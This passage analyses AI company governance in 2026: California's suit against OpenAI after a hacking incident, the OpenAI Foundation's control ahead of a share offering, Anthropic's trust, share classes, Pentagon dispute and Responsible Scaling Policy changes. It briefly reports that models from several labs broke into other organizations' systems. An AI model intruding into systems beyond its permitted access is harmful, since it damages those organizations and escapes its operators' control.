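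The remedies are also clearer than under the memorandum, which sets no penalty for a breach. According to Vinyas, Bonta is seeking court orders to stop the unsafe practices, repayment of money, the surrender of profits, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Counting each of 80 incidents as one violation would bring it to $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, while counting each of a million misled customers would bring it to $2.5 billion.

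Bonta may also have had political reasons, since a suit under the agreement would have invited people to ask whether he had settled for too little in 2025. His choice does not show that the agreement is useless, because it may have helped him obtain information and he can still bring a claim under it or under charity law. But a year after negotiating special protections for OpenAI's mission, he responded to the company's worst known safety failure with laws that he could have used against a company without such a mission.

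Fifteen other states joined in demanding transparency about the incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). Florida, Texas and eight other states have sued OpenAI, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Vinyas notes that some of them want more than Bonta does, including a halt to new models until outside experts have verified the safeguards.

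The charitable structure complicates any award against OpenAI. Musk wanted the money to go to the Foundation, but Bonta has made the Foundation a defendant, so any award it paid would come from charitable assets that his office is supposed to protect. Even if only OpenAI Group paid, the Foundation would bear part of the loss through its shares.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that he also pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published. He said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office on standards for the whole industry. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organizations' systems,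 but this does not answer the allegations that OpenAI ignored its own warnings and withheld information from investigators. No court has yet ruled on either allegation.

### What a share offering could change

In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork to sell shares to the public, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026), and it reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner. An offering would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation's Class N shares would still give it the sole right to appoint directors. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that this right and the committee's contractual powers will survive.

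Other shareholders can remove a director with two-thirds of the votes, and issuing new shares would make it harder for the Foundation to block them. The table assumes that every share has one vote and that the Foundation opposes the removal. Not For Private Gain calculated that the Foundation's 26% stake would have fallen to 22.3% if OpenAI issued only new shares in its March 2026 fundraising. The third row assumes a public offering in which new shares make up a tenth of the company.

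| Foundation's stake | Share of all other votes needed to remove a director |
|---|---|
| 26% (October 2025) | 90% |
| 22.3% (after the March 2026 fundraising) | 86% |
| 20.1% (after the assumed offering) | 83% |
| 10% (after many more share issues or sales) | 74% |

Removing a director would remain hard in all these cases. A greater danger is that bankers or large investors ask for different terms before the offering, such as new stock with a vote on directors. The Foundation would have to agree in writing, but nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board and may want the offering to succeed. Once the shares trade, the directors would also see how every safety decision affects the share price. If the committee halted a major release and the stock fell by 10%, the Foundation could lose well over $10 billion in a day.

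Going public could help the mission in other ways. US securities rules generally require a company that goes public to file its certificate and its most important contracts, which might reveal the committee's powers. Shareholders could also sue over the directors' balancing duty with a stake of $2 million, instead of the roughly $17 billion needed at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation.

EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition of California nonprofits, wants Bonta to act before then. It has asked him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to review whether the Foundation's governance protects them, according to the Economic Security Project. An offering would make any shortfall in what the Foundation received in 2025 harder to correct. Before an offering, OpenAI could give the Foundation more shares at the expense of Microsoft, employees and other investors who took part in the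 deal. Afterward, part of the cost would fall on people who had bought their shares at the market price, and a court would be more reluctant to make them pay.

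## Anthropic's public-benefit purpose, its trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, before OpenAI did. No charity controls it. Instead, a trust elects most of its directors, and since the offering its seven co-founders have also held a special share that carries a majority of the general shareholder vote. Public investors cannot outvote either the trust or the founders.

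### A purpose that does not mention AGI

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation states its public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Because this wording does not mention AGI, it applies to the models Anthropic sells today, without anyone having to decide whether AGI has arrived. But people who agree that a company should develop AI responsibly can still disagree about whether almost any particular release is responsible.

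Anthropic's purpose is an activity, developing and maintaining advanced AI, so its directors would find it easier to justify delaying a model than closing the business to help a rival. OpenAI's mission is an outcome, which it could fulfill by helping someone else build AGI safely.

Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors must balance its public-benefit purpose against stockholders' returns and the interests of people the company affects. When Anthropic described this duty to investors, it used the ordinary terms of Delaware law and included nothing like the mission-only rule that OpenAI accepted for safety decisions. Directors whom the trust elects have the same duty as the others. Because Anthropic is not part of a charity, no attorney general has the special authority over it that the attorneys general of California and Delaware have over OpenAI.

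Anthropic plans to report on its purpose every year, which is more often than Delaware requires. The first report, its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), assesses its progress toward five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, wrote in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take its progress "on faith." But the company chose the goals and assessed its own progress. The trust contributed two pages of commentary at the end.

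### A trust without beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows. Its trustees serve a stated purpose, and nobody is entitled to the property. That property is one share of Class T stock, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove most of Anthropic's directors.

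A trust without beneficiaries needs someone else to hold the trustees to their duty. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical forum post, quotes Anthropic's outside lawyers as saying that the trust agreement gave the right of enforcement to the company and to groups of stockholders who had owned enough equity for long enough. This left enforcement in court to the company the trustees oversee and its investors, who have more reason to complain about trustees who are too strict than about trustees who are too lenient.

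Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees. Zinner (2026), citing the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the trustees have since chosen one another by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. Investors don't vote on who becomes a trustee.

One of the five positions was vacant at the time of the offering. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other four trustees:

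- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the October filing expressly denies the trustees authority over Anthropic's day-to-day management and strategy. They can give advice and choose directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it can do so only indirectly, when the directors it chooses vote them down.

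The trustees can use that power in time only if they know about major steps in advance. Under the certificate in force before the offering, Anthropic had to notify them before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. An earlier version required five calendar days' notice before a sale of stock carrying half or more of the votes, according to the forum post *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*. Five days is enough to call a meeting, but probably not to find and elect a new director.

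### How the trust gained a majority of the board seats

Anthropic promised in its 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that the trustees would choose a growing share of the board, and eventually a majority. In early 2024 they chose one of the five directors. They were due to gain the right to choose two that July and three in November, according to an update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The board later expanded to seven seats, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of them.

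The trust's right to elect a majority of the board does not guarantee that its appointees make up a majority, because some of its seats may be vacant. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, joined the board as a trust appointee on April 14, 2026. Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, left on May 22, so all four of the trust's seats were full for at most about five weeks that spring.

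*Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that the trust had still not replaced Kreps by October 7. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust (Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell) and three elected by stockholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie if he had no conflict of interest. So for more than four months, management's side could have won any vote that split the board between these two groups, because the deciding vote belonged to the executive whom the trust is supposed to oversee. Nobody has reported such a vote, and the trustees may simply have been choosing carefully.

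### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's offering created new classes of stock, so owning a large part of the company no longer means having a large say in it.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote, divided among all Class A shares | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
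| F | A company that the co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |

The general vote decides ordinary shareholder matters and elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The co-founders win it whenever most of them agree, because the Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote no matter how many Class A shares are issued. An investor who bought a tenth of all the Class A stock would have just under 5% of the general vote.

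Each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg estimates that a separate block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The seven co-founders therefore own about a tenth of the company. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they do, they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still control the general vote.

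Two rules limit the Class F share. If a majority of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three co-founders favor a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders support it 60% to 40%. The Class F votes also split 60% to 40%, and the proposal passes. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained members of the co-founders' company for 90 days. The trust's Class T share does not expire in this way.

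Class N stock keeps Anthropic's largest business partners from voting in its elections. Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the offering and Google 13.4%. In a private sale at the same time as the offering, seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, bought a further $26 billion of Class N stock. The 846.8 million shares that Anthropic put into its own Public Benefit Fund, worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83, are also Class N. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation's stake, they give the fund no control over the company.

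Giving shares to charity will not necessarily disperse voting power either. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) reports that two agreements among the exhibits to the October filing irrevocably give Dario Amodei the votes of shares belonging to two charities. Rijo also found that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a rival.

### Who can overrule the trust

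Before the offering, Anthropic's certificate protected the trust well. A review of the September 2026 version found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. Class T stock could be converted into ordinary shares, which would have ended the trust's power, but only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several other classes.

The trust agreement was the weak point because a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees. Anthropic's outside lawyers described this power in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as "a kind of failsafe" that protected stockholders. The required supermajority was to grow as Anthropic gained experience and its technology became more powerful. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automatically compiled reference page,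 one route to amending the trust's provisions required 85% of the voting power from November 2025. That figure comes from an older certificate, so it is only a rough guide to the position just before the offering. Fried and Reiter called the stockholders' power to end the trust Anthropic's "kill switch."

Since the offering, the power to overrule the trust seems to have moved from investors to insiders. After a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the co-founders can overrule the trust "with the employees." His summary does not specify the majority they would need. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a less specific but compatible account, in which changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties.

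| Decision | Before the offering | After the offering |
|---|---|---|
| Elect most directors | The trust, four of seven | The trust, four of seven, though one seat needs an extra approval |
| Elect the other three | Common stockholders (two) and voting preferred stockholders (one) | The general vote, in which the co-founders have 50.1% |
| Choose trustees | The trustees | The trustees, after notice to a board committee |
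| Change or end the trust without the trustees' consent | A supermajority of stockholders, possibly 85% | The co-founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |

The difficulty of winning the vote would depend heavily on the majority required. If an 85% rule applied to the present general vote, the co-founders would need 34.9 percentage points beyond their own 50.1%, or about 70% of all the Class A votes. They could probably get that only with broad support from outside investors. If they instead needed only a simple majority of the employees' Class E votes, the voters would be people they had hired, many of whom own stock that would rise if the company earned more.

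The co-founders cannot change the purpose clause alone. The board has to propose any amendment, so the four trust-elected directors could refuse to start the process. The co-founders could defeat an amendment that the board proposed. But if both groups wanted a weaker purpose, public shareholders would not have the votes to prevent it.

### If the trust's directors blocked a release

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that it expects to bring in $5 billion in three months, about 30% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz reports for the third quarter of 2026. Testers find that the model can help people plan attacks on power grids, and better safeguards would take six months. All seven co-founders want to release it with partial safeguards, but the four directors whom the trust elected want to wait.

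The directors would first have to make sure that the decision was theirs. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any "explicit mandate" for leaving such decisions to Anthropic's board. But Delaware law gives a board final authority over a company's business, so a majority could vote to hold the model back. With every seat full, they would win four to three. If one of the trust's seats were empty, the vote would be tied, and under the September 2026 certificate, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie in favor of release.

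If the directors won, Anthropic's managers would have to obey, and the board could dismiss any who refused.

The co-founders' 50.1% would be of little immediate use. They could replace the three directors who already agreed with them, but not the four who did not. They also could not order the release by a shareholder vote, because shareholders of a Delaware corporation elect the board but do not run the business. They could try to change one director's mind, or ask the trustees to remove a director. If both failed, they could ask the employees to join them in overruling the trust.

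The trustees could not halt the model themselves, but they could support their directors and replace one who was about to give in. One of the seats requires extra approval, which might slow them down when speed mattered.

Public shareholders could sell their stock. Anyone with $2 million of it could also sue the directors for balancing the three interests badly, but would probably lose. The business partners with Class N stock could not vote on the matter, but some have contracts that would make the delay more expensive. Rijo reports that Google can tie its funding of Anthropic to revenue targets. About $10 billion of that funding was still undrawn after the offering, so if Anthropic missed its targets because it had held back its best model, it might have trouble getting the money. Zinner cautions that such rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

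At OpenAI in 2023, employees defeated a board by threatening to leave for Microsoft. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and if Mowshowitz is right, they could also help defeat the trust by voting. Those who join a rival lose their Class E stock and so can't vote it afterward, but that rule doesn't discourage those who stay from voting. The co-founders would also risk losing the Class F share by walking out. It would disappear after 90 days if five of the seven left and gave up their membership in the company that holds it.

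The directors would therefore win at first, and the co-founders would need allies to overturn the directors' decision. How long the directors could resist would depend mainly on whether the staff sided with them.

### What Anthropic told investors about profit and purpose

On the cover of its October filing, Anthropic disclosed its "novel capital and corporate governance structure" and its duty to balance stockholders' interests against its public benefit. In a passage that Lichtenberg quotes, it also told investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes or the election of directors, "regardless of how they vote."

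The company also told investors that it is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some requirements, including having a majority of independent directors. The trustees' choices therefore do more than Nasdaq's rules to determine whether most of Anthropic's directors are independent of its managers.

Investors in technology companies often have weak voting rights. According to figures that Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. In most such companies, though, founders hold the extra votes and may use them to pursue profit in their own way. Besides weak voting rights, Anthropic's investors accepted a board majority chosen by people with no financial stake in the company.

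Such warnings protect a company more than its purpose. A shareholder who later complained that Anthropic had put safety ahead of returns would have to explain why the warning in the filing was inadequate, but Anthropic's directors remain free to put returns first. OpenAI's old notice to investors went further by putting the mission ahead of profit.

Mowshowitz thought the filing understated Anthropic's commitment to safety. He found existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future) "mentioned briefly," and concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" so that it would sound like a normal company. He also read the filing as ruling out Anthropic slowing down on its own. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would adopt the other "Pacing the Frontier" measures only if the whole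 industry did. It expected to lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI.

If Mowshowitz is right about the tone, the filing could cause trouble later. If directors gave up several billion dollars for safety, they would face investors who had bought the stock on a more reassuring description. Those investors would have a weak legal case, given the warnings about balancing, but they could sell their shares. The falling price would hurt employees whom the co-founders might need as allies. The shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, above the offer price, which shows that many investors will accept having almost no say. It doesn't show that they expect to give up returns for the company's public-benefit purpose.

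### The arguments over the structure

Anthropic's main argument for the trust is that some people with no financial stake in the company's sales should judge its conduct. When Bernanke became a trustee in 2026, Anthropic described the trust as an independent body that "works to hold Anthropic to its mission." The lawyers who helped design it more modestly called it an experiment. The failsafe makes sense in an experiment, because people trying an untested form of governance have good reason to keep a way to correct it.

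The argument for the co-founders' votes is that they started the company with this purpose, so they are more likely to resist if investors accumulate votes to press for faster growth. Anthropic called them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan. Without the Class F share, public shareholders could elect three directors and put more pressure on the other four.

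But the co-founders have a lot of money at stake. At the offer price, each co-founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, and the 20% they have not pledged to give away would be worth about $4 billion. They also run the company, and people tend to judge their own products generously. Their votes protect Anthropic's purpose from outside investors, but if they are mistaken about a model, only the trust and its directors could stop them.

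The older criticism, made in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, was that the trust might have little power if stockholders could change or abolish it. The post added that outsiders could not judge this, because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the size of the supermajority needed. An update to the post welcomed the plan to let the trust elect three of five directors, but the concern about investors' power remained.

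The offering has addressed part of that criticism. Rijo reports that Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the co-founders' agreement as exhibits to the October filing, four days after Bilanz's article called the trust opaque. Large investors with Class N stock cannot vote on general matters, which makes an investors' revolt against the trust harder to organize. However, the danger the post described largely remains in a different form, because employees and co-founders can also have financial reasons to want a release that the trust's directors oppose.

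Some details also remain secret. In October, loops pointed out that the trust did not have to make its own public filings. The certificate referred to a separate voting agreement, which loops could not find and which might have required the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Rijo's list of exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement but no document called a voting agreement. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, so outsiders cannot work out how much a delayed model would cost the company.

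Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough co-founders have left, but he objects to its membership, which he thinks looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." The October filing lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, yet none of the four trustees then in office had made a career in it. The original five trustees included Paul Christiano, the AI safety specialist who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. The trust's recent choices for Anthropic's board also come from outside the field. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan all made their names as business executives.

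This matters most in a case like the blocked release. Experienced executives know how to question a chief executive and run an orderly process, which OpenAI's board failed to do in 2023. But to hold back a profitable model, they would have to trust the testers' judgment over that of the co-founders, several of whom are leading AI researchers. Directors without a background in AI research may find that hard unless they have expert advisers who do not report to management. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people to oversee such decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals," but the decisions would also depend on their knowledge.

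Frazier discussed the filing on a podcast with Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School and studies unequal voting rights. They asked how a company's promise to take precautions could last "even when in stark tension with profit" (Frazier, 2026, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*). Anthropic's structure should hold up well against pressure from public shareholders, who can neither remove the trust's directors nor outvote the co-founders. It is less durable against the co-founders and staff acting together, because they can overrule the trust. This power lets them correct trustees who misunderstand the technology, but they could also use it to override well-informed trustees who oppose their plans.

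## Anthropic's decisions when its purpose and its business conflicted

In 2026 Anthropic made three decisions where following its public-benefit purpose could lose it money or slow it down. It refused the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, rewrote its rules on when to hold back a model, and decided how far it would slow down if its rivals did not.

### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It did not object to military work in general, and it loosened its terms for national security customers. But its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing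 a federal appeals court's opinion.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

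The $200 million contract was small, about 0.6% of the $33.2 billion in revenue that Lévesque cites for the first nine months of 2026. The designation was a much bigger threat. CGTN (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's executives said it could cost billions of dollars in lost business and reputational damage. Hegseth's first order could have done even more harm, because Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, also sell to the Pentagon.

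The restrictions that took effect were narrower. MeriTalk reported that after the first court rulings in the spring, contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and other government agencies could remain customers. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly, though that does not show how much business the company lost.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against them in August. She wrote that the law did not allow "sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views," according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios said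 it expected the government to appeal.

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25 by a vote of two to one. The Pentagon can therefore continue removing Claude from its systems and prevent contractors from using it in defense work. Anthropic said it was considering further review (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

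The appeals court's reasoning made Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude a commercial disadvantage. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform functions the department considered authorized. A company that is willing to refuse some uses of its product may look unreliable to a customer that wants no limits. Other companies with a public mission now know that a government can respond to a refusal with penalties far larger than the value of the contract.

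Anthropic's purpose did not clearly require the refusal. "Responsible development" of AI for humanity's long-term benefit could mean keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. But a director could have argued that a less careful supplier would take Anthropic's place, so humanity would be better off if Anthropic stayed and advised the military. The directors' duty to balance interests would have protected them whichever they chose.

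This is still the best evidence that Anthropic will accept a loss for its principles. It faced commercial and political pressure to give in, and it kept its limits even after the designation had made the consequences clear. The refusal may also have helped Anthropic commercially by impressing customers and recruits who disliked the Pentagon's terms, but that benefit was less certain than the harm from an official blacklist.

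The evidence about Anthropic's governance is much more limited. Huamani attributes the refusal to Amodei and mentions neither the trust nor a board vote. An ordinary company's board could also have refused by arguing that the limits protected the company's reputation and long-term value.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The first version, published in September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the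 risks acceptable. That description made no exception for rivals' actions.

Anthropic replaced this commitment on February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth met Amodei. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Subject | Commitment in version 3.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Training and releasing dangerous models | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors | General promise to pause dropped |
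| Models that help amateurs make known biological or chemical weapons | Maintain or improve the existing protections | Kept |
| AI that could greatly speed up research | Security projects, internal monitoring, alignment tests and published reports, with no guarantee of safety | Weakened, because the stricter standard is now a recommendation to the industry |
| Explaining the risks | A public Risk Report every three to six months | Added |

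Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The policy defines this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic would then wait until it had a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Waiting would shrink its lead, so the delay could end before the safety work was finished.

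In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such models, or is close to having them, can make a strong case that the models are safe. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each about to finish a highly capable model. One rival has excellent safeguards, the other has poor ones, and Anthropic has not finished its own. Neither promise would apply, because one requires Anthropic to be in the lead and the other requires every competitor to be careful. If the careful rival had a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic would have to make a "significant effort" to match it, but would not necessarily have to delay anything.

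Anthropic's commitment is almost the reverse of OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI promised to stop competing if a careful rival came close to AGI first, whereas Anthropic promises to hold back when it is ahead or when everyone else is careful. In a close race where only some developers are careful, which is the situation that worries both companies, Anthropic's policy lets the company decide for itself whether to hold back.

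### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This could well be true in a particular race, but every company in a race can make the same argument, and it nearly always favors continuing.

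The policy includes a check on this argument. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, approve each Risk Report and then send it to the board and the trust. If the case for proceeding depends heavily on the risks that other developers' AI already poses, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. The trustees could therefore refuse approval when management has the most convenient excuse for proceeding.

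Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others did not, had "not yet arisen." It therefore gave up the promise before it had to pause because of it. But its models were getting closer to triggering requirements under the old rules. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult." If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to argue that it had mitigated the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.

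Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake. It raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation that month, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. There is no public evidence that investors asked for the change, but a promise to stop work whenever safety fell behind would have worried investors buying shares at that price.

The person who led the rewrite defended it in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post also accepts that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast," and that the company was responsible for this. A commenter on the post at LessWrong replied that Anthropic could have stated the condition if its promise was conditional, and that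 the old text read as unconditional.

The commenter reads the promise, as Anthropic summarized it, more accurately, but the post is right about the power to change it. The board approves changes that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose, and it only has to consult the trust. The old policy therefore bound the board only as long as the board wished. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments," but he preferred that it change the policy openly rather than quietly break the promise later.

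Later versions did not restore any of the general promise to pause. Version 3.1, in April, made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but did not require it to. Version 3.2 came later that month, two months after the company dropped the promise, and expanded the trust's role. The trustees can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, they must approve the choice of reviewers, and the company must brief them regularly. These are the clearest powers over safety decisions that Anthropic has given the trust, apart from choosing directors.

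### Slowing down alone

In the fall of 2026, Amodei proposed that companies admit "embedded evaluators," outsiders with employee-like access. He also proposed that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed on its own only to admitting the evaluators, and Mowshowitz found the same position in its October filing.

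Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, by more than a month to protect its models from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue.

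On November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading, Anthropic went somewhat further. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns. This may be the delay the prospectus mentioned. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" and that the company moved more than 100 employees to safety work. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

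| Measure | What Anthropic does alone | What it wants from others |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Has begun working with them | A legal requirement for frontier developers |
| Wait before a new model helps build its successor | 14 days | 60 to 90 days, by law |
| Slower training | At least six weeks' delay for its next model | Governments and industry to set the pace together |
| Stopping altogether | Only if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely | No pause, which Amodei calls infeasible and undesirable |

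The waiting period matters more when models follow one another quickly. If a generation takes six months to build and the full wait adds to that time, 14 days lengthens the cycle by about 8%, and 90 days by about half. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by almost half, and a 90-day wait would make it four times as long. Anthropic's own limit slows its development only a little now, but would slow it much more during the runaway progress the limit is meant to prevent, as long as the company kept the limit.

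Amodei's conditions have also shifted. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development if the leading laboratories joined and could show they were complying, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposed stopping or pausing because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes it can be built safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he wrote. Unlike the June proposal, this promise doesn't require rivals to act too, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

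The cost of the November delay is hard to estimate. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $7.8 billion in six weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would cost nearly $800 million, less whatever Anthropic earned by using the idle computers for something else. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges to slow down had already worried some start-up customers. Investors seemed less concerned. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or thought that it made a law binding on Anthropic's rivals more likely.

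No published account describes the trust taking part in these decisions. The board had a formal role in the October filing, because US securities law requires a majority of directors to sign a registration statement. A signature shows that a director accepted the statement's description of the company's plans, but not that anyone on the board pressed for a slower pace.

### Whether the legal form or the founders explain the choices

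Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to make choices that fit its mission. One explanation is that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may lawfully accept such losses. The founders can therefore openly promise to accept them without inviting a lawsuit they might lose.

The other explanation is that the founders do what they think best and the purpose is broad enough to cover it. Two decisions in the last week of February support this view. Within three days, Anthropic dropped a general promise to pause and refused to drop two limits on military use. It could defend both decisions as responsible development, but it could have defended the opposite decisions the same way, so the purpose doesn't explain why it made them.

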